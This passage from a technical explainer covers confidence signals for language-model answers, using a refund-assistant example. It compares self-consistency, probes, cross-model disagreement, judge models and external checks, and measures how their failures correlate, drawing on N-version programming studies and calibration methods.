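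Methods of this kind assume that right answers resemble the other samples more than wrong answers do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues tested this assumption in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025). They used eight datasets covering question answering, summaries and database queries, and found that the assumption often holds. They caution that a difference in averages over a whole dataset does not show that it holds for each question, which is where a system would rely on it.

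Entropy across sampled answers fails as a signal when the model repeats the same wrong answer, because the entropy is then 0. The outdated policy could lead the model to give five identical refusals. More samples would not help, since the error comes from what the model reads or has learned, not from randomness in its output.

Samples can also disagree because a question is unclear, even when the model has the information to answer it. Nan and colleagues give the example of asking who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Robert Borden held the office until July, when Arthur Meighen took over, so some samples give Borden and others Meighen. They used another model to classify, from the answers, whether the uncertainty came from an unclear question or missing knowledge. After they clarified the questions, uncertainty fell sharply in the cases classified as unclear and changed little in those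 classified as missing knowledge. In the shop, the system could ask the customer to clarify an unclear request, which is usually cheaper than having an employee review it.

The best of these signals for ranking answers varies with the model and the task. With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, Nan and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.891 from agreement among samples, 0.694 from token probability and 0.636 from stated confidence. With the smaller Llama model on TriviaQA, Hobelsberger and colleagues got a higher AUROC from token probability (0.841) than from agreement (0.793).

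### Agreement across rephrased questions

Repeated sampling uses the same request each time, so it can miss an error that one wording triggers on every run. To look for such errors, a system can have a model reword the request in several ways that should all lead to the same verdict, run the assistant on each version, and compare the results. Like repeated sampling, this needs only text and several runs.

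Even strong models give unstable answers to easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the mugs without steam in a photo. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related tasks. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated runs and across the tasks in a family, and individual models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%.

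Some of that fall is arithmetic, since four independent attempts that each succeed 97% of the time will all succeed only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than a random set of easy questions, because each family started from a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts. The result combines instability between runs with instability between related tasks, so it doesn't show how many errors rewording alone would catch. It does show that a model can score well on single attempts even when a second attempt would reveal a problem in many cases.

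Rephrasing cannot reveal an error that has nothing to do with the wording. The rewritten requests would reach the assistant with the same outdated policy and the same photo of the kettle. Photos are a particular worry because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A careless rewrite can also cause a false flag. If "arrived broken" becomes "broke", the correct verdict may change, so the answers may disagree even when both are right.

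### Probes on internal activations

A probe uses the numbers inside the model instead of its text. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer while the model produces an answer, a simple probe computes

$$c_{\text{probe}} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The builder fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on past outputs that someone has marked right or wrong. A probe adds very little computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models behind an interface that returns only text. Tao and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison for that reason.

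A probe may detect uncertainty in a model's activations that doesn't appear in its text, which makes it a promising signal to combine with stated confidence. But both signals come from the same model, and if the model has learned something false, its activations may look much as they do for a true belief. A probe is also limited by the labeled examples used to train it. If those examples cover only requests about broken goods, the probe hasn't been trained to recognize errors in requests about late deliveries. The builder must also choose where in the output to take the activations. At the final verdict of a long chain of reasoning, a probe may provide little information beyond the decision token's probability.

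### Cross-model disagreement

A second model from a different company has had different training, so it may not share the first model's false beliefs. The most detailed test of this idea is *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, by Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues. They start from $n$ answers $r_1, \dots, r_n$ by the model under test and a function $s$ that scores how similar two answers are in meaning, with 1 for the same meaning. The uncertainty within the model is the average difference between its own answers:

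$$U_{\text{within}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(r_k, r_j)$$

They then compare those answers with $n$ answers from each of $m$ models, where $r_j^{(i)}$ is answer $j$ from model $i$:

$$U_{\text{total}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m\,n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s\bigl(r_k, r_j^{(i)}\bigr), \qquad U_{\text{between}} = U_{\text{total}} - U_{\text{within}}$$

Suppose the refund assistant answers "refuse" twice, and $s$ is 1 when two answers give the same verdict and 0 otherwise. The uncertainty within the model is 0. If one of four other models also answers "refuse" both times and the other three answer "approve" both times, the total uncertainty is 0.75, all of it between models. The total is the sum of the two parts, and it also equals the average difference between the assistant's answers and the other models' answers, so a system that uses only the total can compute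 it directly.

The experiment used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, on ten tasks with 100 prompts each. Each model took a turn as the one being tested. To keep the total number of samples equal, Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of the five. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, marked the answers right or wrong against reference answers. The table shows six of the tasks, averaged over the five models. Its last two columns give the accuracy when the system withholds the 20% of answers with the highest uncertainty.

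| Task | AUROC, within | AUROC, between | AUROC, total | Accuracy at 80% answered, within | Accuracy at 80% answered, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (several facts needed) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| CoQA (conversation) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| German–English translation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 69.0% | 70.2% |
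| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 75.0% | 73.0% |

The combined score had a higher average AUROC than within-model uncertainty on all ten tasks, with gains from 0.02 to 0.15. Of the large gains, the one on HotpotQA is the most convincing, because each model made fewer than ten errors on CoQA and the translation task, so a few cases could change the AUROC a lot. The benefits for abstention were smaller. On HotpotQA, AUROC rose by 0.15, but the accuracy of the remaining answers rose by only three percentage points. At that level of abstention, the combined score did better on eight tasks and worse on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. It did better on all ten when the error rate was averaged over all levels of abstention.

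Disagreement between models is often a poor signal by itself. On TriviaQA its AUROC was 0.60, against 0.77 for within-model uncertainty. But it separates right answers from wrong ones best where a model's own samples vary least, a pattern that held for each of the five models. This makes it a useful second signal, because a check based on within-model uncertainty accepts those answers. Some earlier methods consult a second model only when the first model's samples already vary, so they miss confident errors.

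Drawing more samples from the same model helped less than sampling from different models. In a separate run on TriviaQA, raising the number of samples from 5 to 20 moved the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.78 to 0.81, while one sample from each of the five models gave 0.89. The scores in that run differ from those in the main experiment, so only the comparison within it is informative. When Hamidieh and colleagues replaced the other companies' models with copies of the same model that had random noise added, the gains were smaller overall.

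Older commercial models also benefited. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models may have more or fewer errors in common, so these gains may not carry over.

Disagreement is most informative when a question has one right answer and the models tend to find it together, because they then agree when they are right and give different answers when they are wrong. A request for a summary has many good answers, so models can differ without any of them being wrong. Weak models can also make a strong model's correct answers look doubtful. On GSM8K, Llama was the most accurate of the five models at 69%, while two others scored below 40%. Adding their answers lowered Llama's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63.

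Agreement between models is misleading when they share a false answer. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, gives some idea of how alike strong models have become. When a model gives the same answer to a riddle as an earlier model, the benchmark reuses the human mark. Those reused marks, together with simple rules for cases such as exact matches and empty outputs, cover about 80% of the leading models' responses but only 2% to 13% of the smallest models' responses. Many of the repeated answers are presumably right, so these figures do not measure shared errors, but they suggest that two leading models can be less of a check on each other than their separate brands imply.

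Models can also disagree about the steps of an argument. Li and colleagues had two models predict each next token in the same written reasoning and counted the tokens where their predictions differed strongly. They started the confidence score at 0.95 and subtracted 0.09 for each such token, with a minimum of 0.05. This score had an ECE of 0.13 across the mathematics benchmarks where averaged token probabilities had an ECE of about 0.4. The method can check text from a closed model by comparing two open models' predictions on it. The builder must first use a small set of examples to choose how large a difference counts.

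### A separate judge model

A judge model receives the request and the finished answer and scores the answer's correctness. This method requires only the text of the answer and access to a second model. Unlike the models compared in cross-model disagreement, the judge is given the answer to assess, so a fluent but wrong justification can inflate its score.

The information a judge receives matters more than who built it. In the experiment by Hamidieh and colleagues, the judge had the reference answers, and GPT-4o gave the same score as Llama 3 70B on 93 of 100 cases. A judge in the refund system has no reference answer, so it has to rely on its own knowledge and the documents the system supplies. If those documents include the outdated policy, the judge will probably approve the mistaken refusal.

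Adding another judge with the same instructions may change very little. In *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, a second judge from a different company, Claude Opus 5.5, regraded 128 answers from each model using the same prompts. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.94, and switching judges moved no model's overall score by more than 1.7 points. When judges agree this closely, the second can change few outcomes. This agreement is reassuring for a benchmark, but a builder can't tell from it how often both judges pass the same wrong answer, because the correlation covers right and wrong answers together.

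Judges also tend to be least reliable on hard cases, where they are most needed. Li and colleagues tested a model trained to grade individual steps of mathematical reasoning. Its ECE was 0.06 to 0.10 on MATH-500, a broad set of problems, and 0.23 to 0.31 on the harder AIME competition problems. A judge that looks well calibrated on ordinary refunds may not be well calibrated on disputed ones.

### Checks against the world

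The result of an external check doesn't depend on how persuasive the answer is or how many models agree with it. But the system needs access to a relevant record, document or test, and each kind of check can catch only some kinds of error.

A schema test checks form, such as whether a refund command contains an order number, an amount and a currency. If the assistant issues a refund of £45 for a kettle that cost £29, the command passes. A database lookup catches the mistake by comparing the amount with the order record. But the order record doesn't show whether the kettle arrived broken or the customer dropped it, so neither check can settle a dispute about that.

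Retrieval finds a passage in a document that supports or contradicts the answer. It would catch the wrong refusal if it searched the current policy, but not if it searched the same outdated copy the assistant used. It can also return an irrelevant passage. The system usually relies on another language model to compare the passage with the answer, so retrieval shares some of the weaknesses of a judge.

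Running a program gives strong evidence about how it handles the inputs it was run on. A program that calculates refunds may pass every test for full refunds but fail on an order with a discount code. If the model that wrote the program also wrote the tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. For example, a model that wrongly treats postage as non-refundable will write a test that expects the refund to leave it out.

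### Choosing a pair

The table brings the signals together. "Text only" means that the system can use a closed model without seeing its probabilities or activations.

| Signal | Evidence it uses | Main blind spot | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the tokens the model wrote | Faulty reasoning that leads clearly to a verdict | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | The model's own rating of its answer | False beliefs, and a habit of giving high numbers | Text only |
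| Self-consistency and semantic entropy | Spread of repeated answers | The same wrong answer every time | Text only, several runs |
| Agreement across rephrased questions | Spread of answers over different wordings | Errors that do not depend on wording, such as a misread photo | Text only, several runs |
| Probe | Activations inside the model | False beliefs, and errors unlike those in its labelled cases | Model internals and labelled outputs |
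| Cross-model disagreement | Answers from other models | False beliefs that the models share | Text only, several models |
| Judge model | The request, the answer and any documents supplied | Errors the judge would also make, and faults in shared documents | Text only, a second model |
| External check | An outside record, a document or a test result | Whatever the record or test does not cover, and errors in the record | The outside system |

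A good rule is to prefer two signals that use different evidence over two that use the same evidence differently. Self-consistency and semantic entropy both summarize the same five answers, so using both adds little to using one. Two judges with the same prompt and documents are nearly as redundant. Self-consistency and an order lookup have much less in common, because self-consistency depends on how the assistant's answers vary between runs, while the lookup depends on what the shop's records contain.

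To apply the rule, the builder can list the errors that would do the most harm and, for each one, ask what would make a candidate signal change. With the outdated policy, self-consistency, rephrasing and a judge given the same document would probably not change. Another model without that document might disagree, but its answer would be a guess about the shop's rules. Only a check against the current policy directly addresses the error. A wrong refund amount can be checked directly against the order record. There is no record to check a customer's account of how the kettle broke, so a second model from another company may be the best signal available.

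The rule is a preference, so it doesn't exclude every pair of signals from one model. In tests by Del and colleagues, stated confidence and self-consistency worked better together than either did alone, so a builder who can get only text from a single model should still consider combining them. Using different evidence is a reason to expect signals to miss different errors, but only a test on labelled errors can show whether they do.

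## Testing whether the signals fail independently

To test whether two signals miss different errors, the shop runs both on past decisions that an employee has marked right or wrong. It then compares their verdicts among the wrong decisions and, separately, among the right ones. The signals are *conditionally independent* if, within each of these groups, one signal's verdict gives no information about the other's. With $F_1$ and $F_2$ for the two verdicts (1 for a flag, 0 for a pass) and $Y$ for correctness, the condition is

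$$\Pr(F_1, F_2 \mid Y) = \Pr(F_1 \mid Y)\,\Pr(F_2 \mid Y) \quad \text{for } Y = 0 \text{ and for } Y = 1.$$

### Why overall agreement misleads

How often the signals agree over all decisions is a poor test of whether they fail independently, although it is easier to measure because it needs no labels. Signals that both track correctness agree often even when their misses are unrelated, and shared misses barely change the agreement rate when few decisions are wrong. In the running example, a tenth of the decisions are wrong. A correlation of 0.5 between the misses triples the errors that get past both signals, but it raises agreement over all decisions only from 88% to 90%, and the correlation between the flags only from 0.46 to 0.54.

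Comparisons between models have the same problem, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a standard correction, error consistency. It starts from $c_{\text{obs}}$, the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and subtracts the share expected from unrelated models with the same accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$:

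$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If this happens on 91% of questions instead, $k$ is 0.5.

### Counting the joint misses

With labels, the shop can measure the dependence directly. Suppose it has 200 wrong decisions, runs both signals on them, and gets these counts.

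| | Second signal misses | Second signal catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal misses | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| First signal catches | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The correlation between two yes-or-no quantities is known as the phi coefficient. Computed on wrong decisions only, it estimates the $\rho$ in the joint miss formula. To get it, multiply the two counts where the signals agree, subtract the product of the two counts where they differ, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

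$$\varphi = \frac{24 \times 144 - 16 \times 16}{\sqrt{40 \times 160 \times 40 \times 160}} = \frac{3{,}200}{6{,}400} = 0.5$$

If the misses were independent, the shop would expect 8 decisions in the top left cell, a joint miss rate of 4% instead of the 12% in the table. The 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate is 8.2% to 17.2% with 24 joint misses and 2.0% to 7.7% with 8, so 200 errors are enough to tell the two cases apart. For $\varphi$, the interval around 0.5 is roughly 0.35 to 0.65. To avoid using a formula, a builder can redraw 200 errors from the table at random, with replacement, a few thousand times and see how much $\varphi$ varies.

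Small correlations are harder to detect. When the true value is zero, the standard error of $\varphi$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.07 for 200 errors, so any estimate between −0.14 and 0.14 is consistent with independence. Narrowing that range to ±0.1 takes almost 400 labelled errors. This difficulty matters most for signals that miss few errors, because even a small correlation multiplies their joint miss rate.

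Some published comparisons use far fewer errors. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models the same 100 trivia questions and compared each answer with three more samples. All three samples supported the wrong answer in four of the first model's nine errors and two of the second's eight. Self-consistency therefore misses some confident errors, but the 95% intervals for the miss rate are wide, at 19% to 73% for the first model and 7% to 59% for the second.

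How the shop finds its errors also affects the result. Customers complain about wrong refusals, but few will complain about a refund they should not have received. Reviewing only flagged decisions is worse, because it finds no errors that got past both signals and so leaves the top left cell empty. A random sample of decisions avoids both problems, but at an error rate of 10% the shop has to label about 2,000 decisions to find 200 errors. It can save work by labelling every flagged decision and, say, one in five of those that both signals passed, then counting each error from the second group five times. The uncertainty still depends on how many errors the shop found in that group before multiplying.

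$\varphi$ can also be moderate when one signal's misses all fall within the other's, if their miss rates differ. Suppose one signal misses 20% of errors and the other misses 10%, all of them among the first signal's misses. Then $\varphi$ is only 0.67, although the first signal catches no errors that the second misses. Checking the joint miss rate alongside $\varphi$ is safer, as is computing both at the thresholds the system will use, because moving a threshold changes which errors a signal misses.

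The right decisions need a separate table, and there a correlation between false flags can reduce the review work. If the shop holds back every decision that either signal flags, an employee has to review about 878 of the 9,000 right decisions when false flags are independent. When false flags have a correlation of 0.5, the two signals flag the same decisions more often, and the number falls to about 664.

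### Programs that people wrote separately

Engineers have tried to get independence through N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and was long too expensive for most uses, but people have returned to it now that language models make extra versions cheap.

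Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of the idea in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students knew the aim of the experiment and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished, and each got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

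Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed. If the failures had been independent, about 126 inputs would have made two or more programs fail.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This second fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program failed whenever the second did.

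Knight and Leveson concluded that the benefit of redundant programs can be much smaller than the independence formula predicts. Their programs were short and the task was unusual, so the factor of ten need not apply elsewhere. But Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov report in *Mitigating potential deviations*, a guide to machine learning in vehicles, that other experiments also found that failures were not independent, including some sponsored by NASA and the nuclear industry.

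### Why hard cases produce joint failures

The students made the same mistakes without communicating. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this is what one should expect whenever some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all programmers whose version would fail on input $x$. For two versions chosen at random, the chance that both fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

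$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the result for independent failures. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 expected under independence.

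Confidence signals behave the same way when some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose 800 of the shop's 1,000 wrong decisions are easy to catch and 200 are hard, and the two signals miss errors independently within each group.

| | Wrong decisions | Each signal misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to catch | 800 | 10%, or 80 | 1%, or 8 |
| Hard to catch | 200 | 60%, or 120 | 36%, or 72 |
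| All | 1,000 | 20%, or 200 | 8%, or 80 |

Each signal still misses 20% overall, but 80 errors get past both, twice as many as if the misses were independent, and $\varphi$ is 0.25. This can happen even when the signals share no model, prompt or document. Almost all the joint misses are hard cases, so it helps to fill in separate tables for different kinds of request, such as simple and disputed refunds. If $\varphi$ is near zero within each kind but not overall, replacing one signal with another of the same sort will not help much. The shop would do better to send the hard kind of request to an employee or find a check that works on it.

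The variance term can outweigh the rest when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a plausible spread of difficulty in which a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs then cut failures about a hundredfold, whereas the independence formula gives a cut of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Reaching a rate below one failure in a billion took 17 programs, rather than the five needed under independence.

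The result is an average over randomly chosen versions, so two particular programs can still fail on entirely different inputs, and two particular signals can have a negative $\varphi$. A builder who chooses signals for their different weaknesses can therefore get fewer joint failures than independence would predict, but has to measure the pair to know.

### Errors that language models share

Like the students' programs, language models from different companies were built by separate teams for much the same tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. On Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On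 Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices.

These match rates matter because cross-model disagreement misses an error only when the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first. The miss rate is the chance that the second model is wrong too, multiplied by the chance that the two wrong answers match. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong, a match rate of 60% gives a miss rate of 30%. If the refund assistant can only choose "approve" or "refuse", two wrong verdicts always match, so the miss rate would rise to 50%.

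Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which pairs of models match most often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the match rate and sharing a base architecture about 8. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than an average pair. Models with different brand names can also be connected. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

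Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of leading models become more alike as the models become more capable. Their measure extends error consistency by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the models' probabilities. With the same measure, they showed that judge models are lenient towards models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama was more accurate, at 51% against 41%. The effect held for all nine judges after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. A judge from another company can therefore still be a weak check if it makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

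More recent models also share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Grouping the models by how often they gave the same answers sorted them more by ability than by developer. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

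The 87% is probably too high as a measure of how much the models have in common. Manrique and colleagues do not define the average precisely, and if it includes questions that only one model got wrong, those count as full agreement. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair, for example because they asked about a document the models did not have. The vote weighted every model equally, and eight of the 15 were right less than 75% of the time, so the vote might have lost to the best model even if the models' errors had been less similar.

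Adding more models stops helping once the errors they share dominate. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated the limit for true-or-false questions. In their model of the problem, each language model has a hidden score on each question, made up of a part that all models share and a part of its own, and it answers wrongly when the score falls below a threshold. Combining many models averages out the individual parts but leaves the shared one. With $a$ for each model's accuracy, $r$ for the correlation between hidden scores and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, even the best way of combining infinitely many models has an error rate of

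$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-a)}{\sqrt{r}}\right).$$

For models that are right 80% of the time, the limit is about 3% when $r$ is 0.2 and about 12% when $r$ is 0.5.

Turkmen and colleagues estimated $r$ for 12 models on 8,366 true-or-false statements made from medical exam questions. The estimates were about 0.7 to 0.8 for two models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 for two from different families. Because $r$ is the correlation between hidden scores, it is higher than $\varphi$ for the same errors. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, an $r$ of 0.7 to 0.8 corresponds to a $\varphi$ of about 0.46 to 0.56, and an $r$ of 0.4 to 0.5 corresponds to a $\varphi$ of about 0.23 to 0.29.

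The practical benefit of mixing families was small. Five models chosen to add new information had a combined error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for models chosen by accuracy alone. The most accurate single model, GPT-5-chat, was wrong 16.9% of the time in one run. A method that put more weight on avoiding similar models never got its error rate below about 17.3%, because it picked weak models.

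The highest correlation comes from forecasting, but it is also the hardest to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so both models' errors contain the same outcome. This alone produces a high correlation. If half of the events happen and two forecasters make unrelated random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. Comparing the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not would remove this effect, just as separating right from wrong decisions does for confidence signals.

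### When trained confidence follows self-consistency

Dependence between two signals from one model can be harder to spot. A builder might train a model to predict its own accuracy and combine that prediction with self-consistency, expecting the training to add information about correctness. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested what models learn from such training. They trained ten small open models, each together with a probe, to estimate their chance of getting a multiple-choice question right before answering it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics not in the training data.

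Training raised the average correlation between confidence and accuracy on the test questions, the usual measure of success, from 0.04 when the untrained models stated their confidence as a number to 0.73. But on science and medicine, the trained models' confidence correlated more strongly with the consistency of their answers than with their accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy.

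Those correlations cover all questions, so some of the 0.94 arises because confidence and consistency both follow correctness. But on many questions where Qwen3.5-9B reliably chose the same wrong option, the trained confidence was also high. Self-consistency misses these errors too, so combining the two signals would add little protection against them.

On arithmetic, where the test questions were very similar to the training questions, the trained confidence followed accuracy almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. Yax and colleagues also found that confidence followed accuracy more closely on individual questions that were more similar to the training data. They suggest that a model can learn from examples how well it does on a familiar topic, but on an unfamiliar one it can rely only on how firmly it believes its answer. For the shop, this means that a signal trained on requests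 about broken goods may add information on those requests but duplicate self-consistency on requests about late deliveries.

The models were compressed, had only a few billion parameters each, and answered without written reasoning, so large reasoning models may differ. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) reports that training improved both calibration and discrimination in fields outside the training data, including medicine and law. The two results are compatible. Consistent answers are more often right, so a signal trained only to follow consistency will still improve on a poor starting point. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, reached a related conclusion from tests in which models could decline to answer. The models' reported confidence predicted whether they would stand by an answer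 better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

Pairing untrained stated confidence with self-consistency may still help, as it did in the tests by Del and colleagues. But Meyer and colleagues found no reliable gain from a fixed mixture of the two on their 100 trivia questions, where stated confidence was already very good (AUROC of about 0.95).

### How to make signals less dependent

Using models from different developers is the most directly measured remedy, and the measurements suggest a modest benefit. In the medical test, correlations were clearly lower across model families than within them. Turkmen and colleagues found a smaller gap on a general knowledge test, where correlations were about 0.8 within OpenAI's models and 0.6 to 0.7 across families. Kim and colleagues found an effect of only 2 to 7 points. Hamidieh and colleagues still got gains from other companies' models,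 which shows that the remedy can be worthwhile. The benefit may shrink if models continue to become more alike as they improve.

A signal that uses different evidence should help more, because it can remove a common cause of failure altogether. If the shop checks decisions against the current policy, an outdated copy in the assistant's database no longer makes every signal fail. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an experimental vehicle that measures distance with both a stereo camera and a laser scanner, and recommend sensors from different manufacturers on separate channels. They also warn against assuming that such channels fail independently. The case for using different evidence rests mostly on engineering experience and causal reasoning, since the studies of shared errors compare models with other models, not with records or tests. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance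 Might Go Wrong*, have little doubt that diversity makes systems more reliable, but think it is very difficult to show by how much.

Separate context means that the second model does not see the first model's answer or reasoning, and ideally gets its own copy of the relevant documents. The evidence that this helps is indirect. When Yaldiz and colleagues gave a model reasoning from another question, it nearly always adopted the conclusion, so a judge that reads the assistant's argument may well adopt its mistake. Separation prevents this copying, but both models can still fail on the same hard cases. Knight and Leveson's students worked without seeing each other's programs, and the programs still failed together far more often than chance would predict. The shop can measure the effect of separation by running the judge on the same 200 errors with and without the assistant's reasoning and comparing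 the joint misses.

There is least evidence for separate calibration data, which means using different labelled cases to train each signal or set its threshold. The argument is that two signals that learn from the same cases will share any flaws in them, such as a type of request that an employee mislabelled or a lack of late deliveries. Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence was most informative near its training data, which makes this plausible, but they did not compare signals trained on different cases. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend different training sets but note that earlier research offered little practical advice on choosing them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off in ordinary programs, where testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

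Splitting the labelled cases between the signals leaves fewer to train each one. With only a few hundred labelled errors, the shop may do better to train both signals on the same cases and keep the rest for measuring $\varphi$. Errors used to train a signal should be left out of that measurement, because the signal will catch more of them than it would of new ones.

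## Calibrating and combining the signals

Suppose self-consistency gives a refund verdict a score of 0.95 and a judge model gives it 0.80. The right combined score could be higher than both, lower than both or in between, depending on whether each score is calibrated, how often the assistant is right overall and how much the two signals overlap. A builder can work it out in four steps. We assume below that the shop has labelled 2,000 randomly chosen decisions, about 200 of them wrong.

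1. Recalibrate each signal on 1,000 of the decisions.
2. Combine the recalibrated scores. If the combining rule has weights to fit, fit them on the same 1,000 decisions.
3. Recalibrate the combined score on another 500.
4. Compare the result with the best single signal on the last 500.

The later steps need decisions that were not used for fitting, because a fitted function nearly always does better on the cases it was fitted to than on new ones.

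### Recalibrating each signal

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression all need a raw score for each past decision and a record of whether the decision was right. The table shows the results of applying them to 200 invented decisions, 180 of them right, from a signal that gives only four different scores.

| Raw score | Decisions | Right | Share right | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
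|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 33 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 120 | 117 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

For temperature scaling, the builder turns each raw score into log-odds, divides by a trial value of $T$ and turns the result back into a probability $g_i$. The *log loss* measures how well these probabilities fit the outcomes $y_i$:

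$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \ln g_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-g_i)\bigr]$$

A computer tries different values of $T$ and keeps the one with the lowest loss, here 1.43. A raw score of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so the builder has to cap it first, for example at 0.99.

Platt scaling adds a second adjustable number. In Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, the formula is

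$$g(s) = \sigma(a s + b),$$

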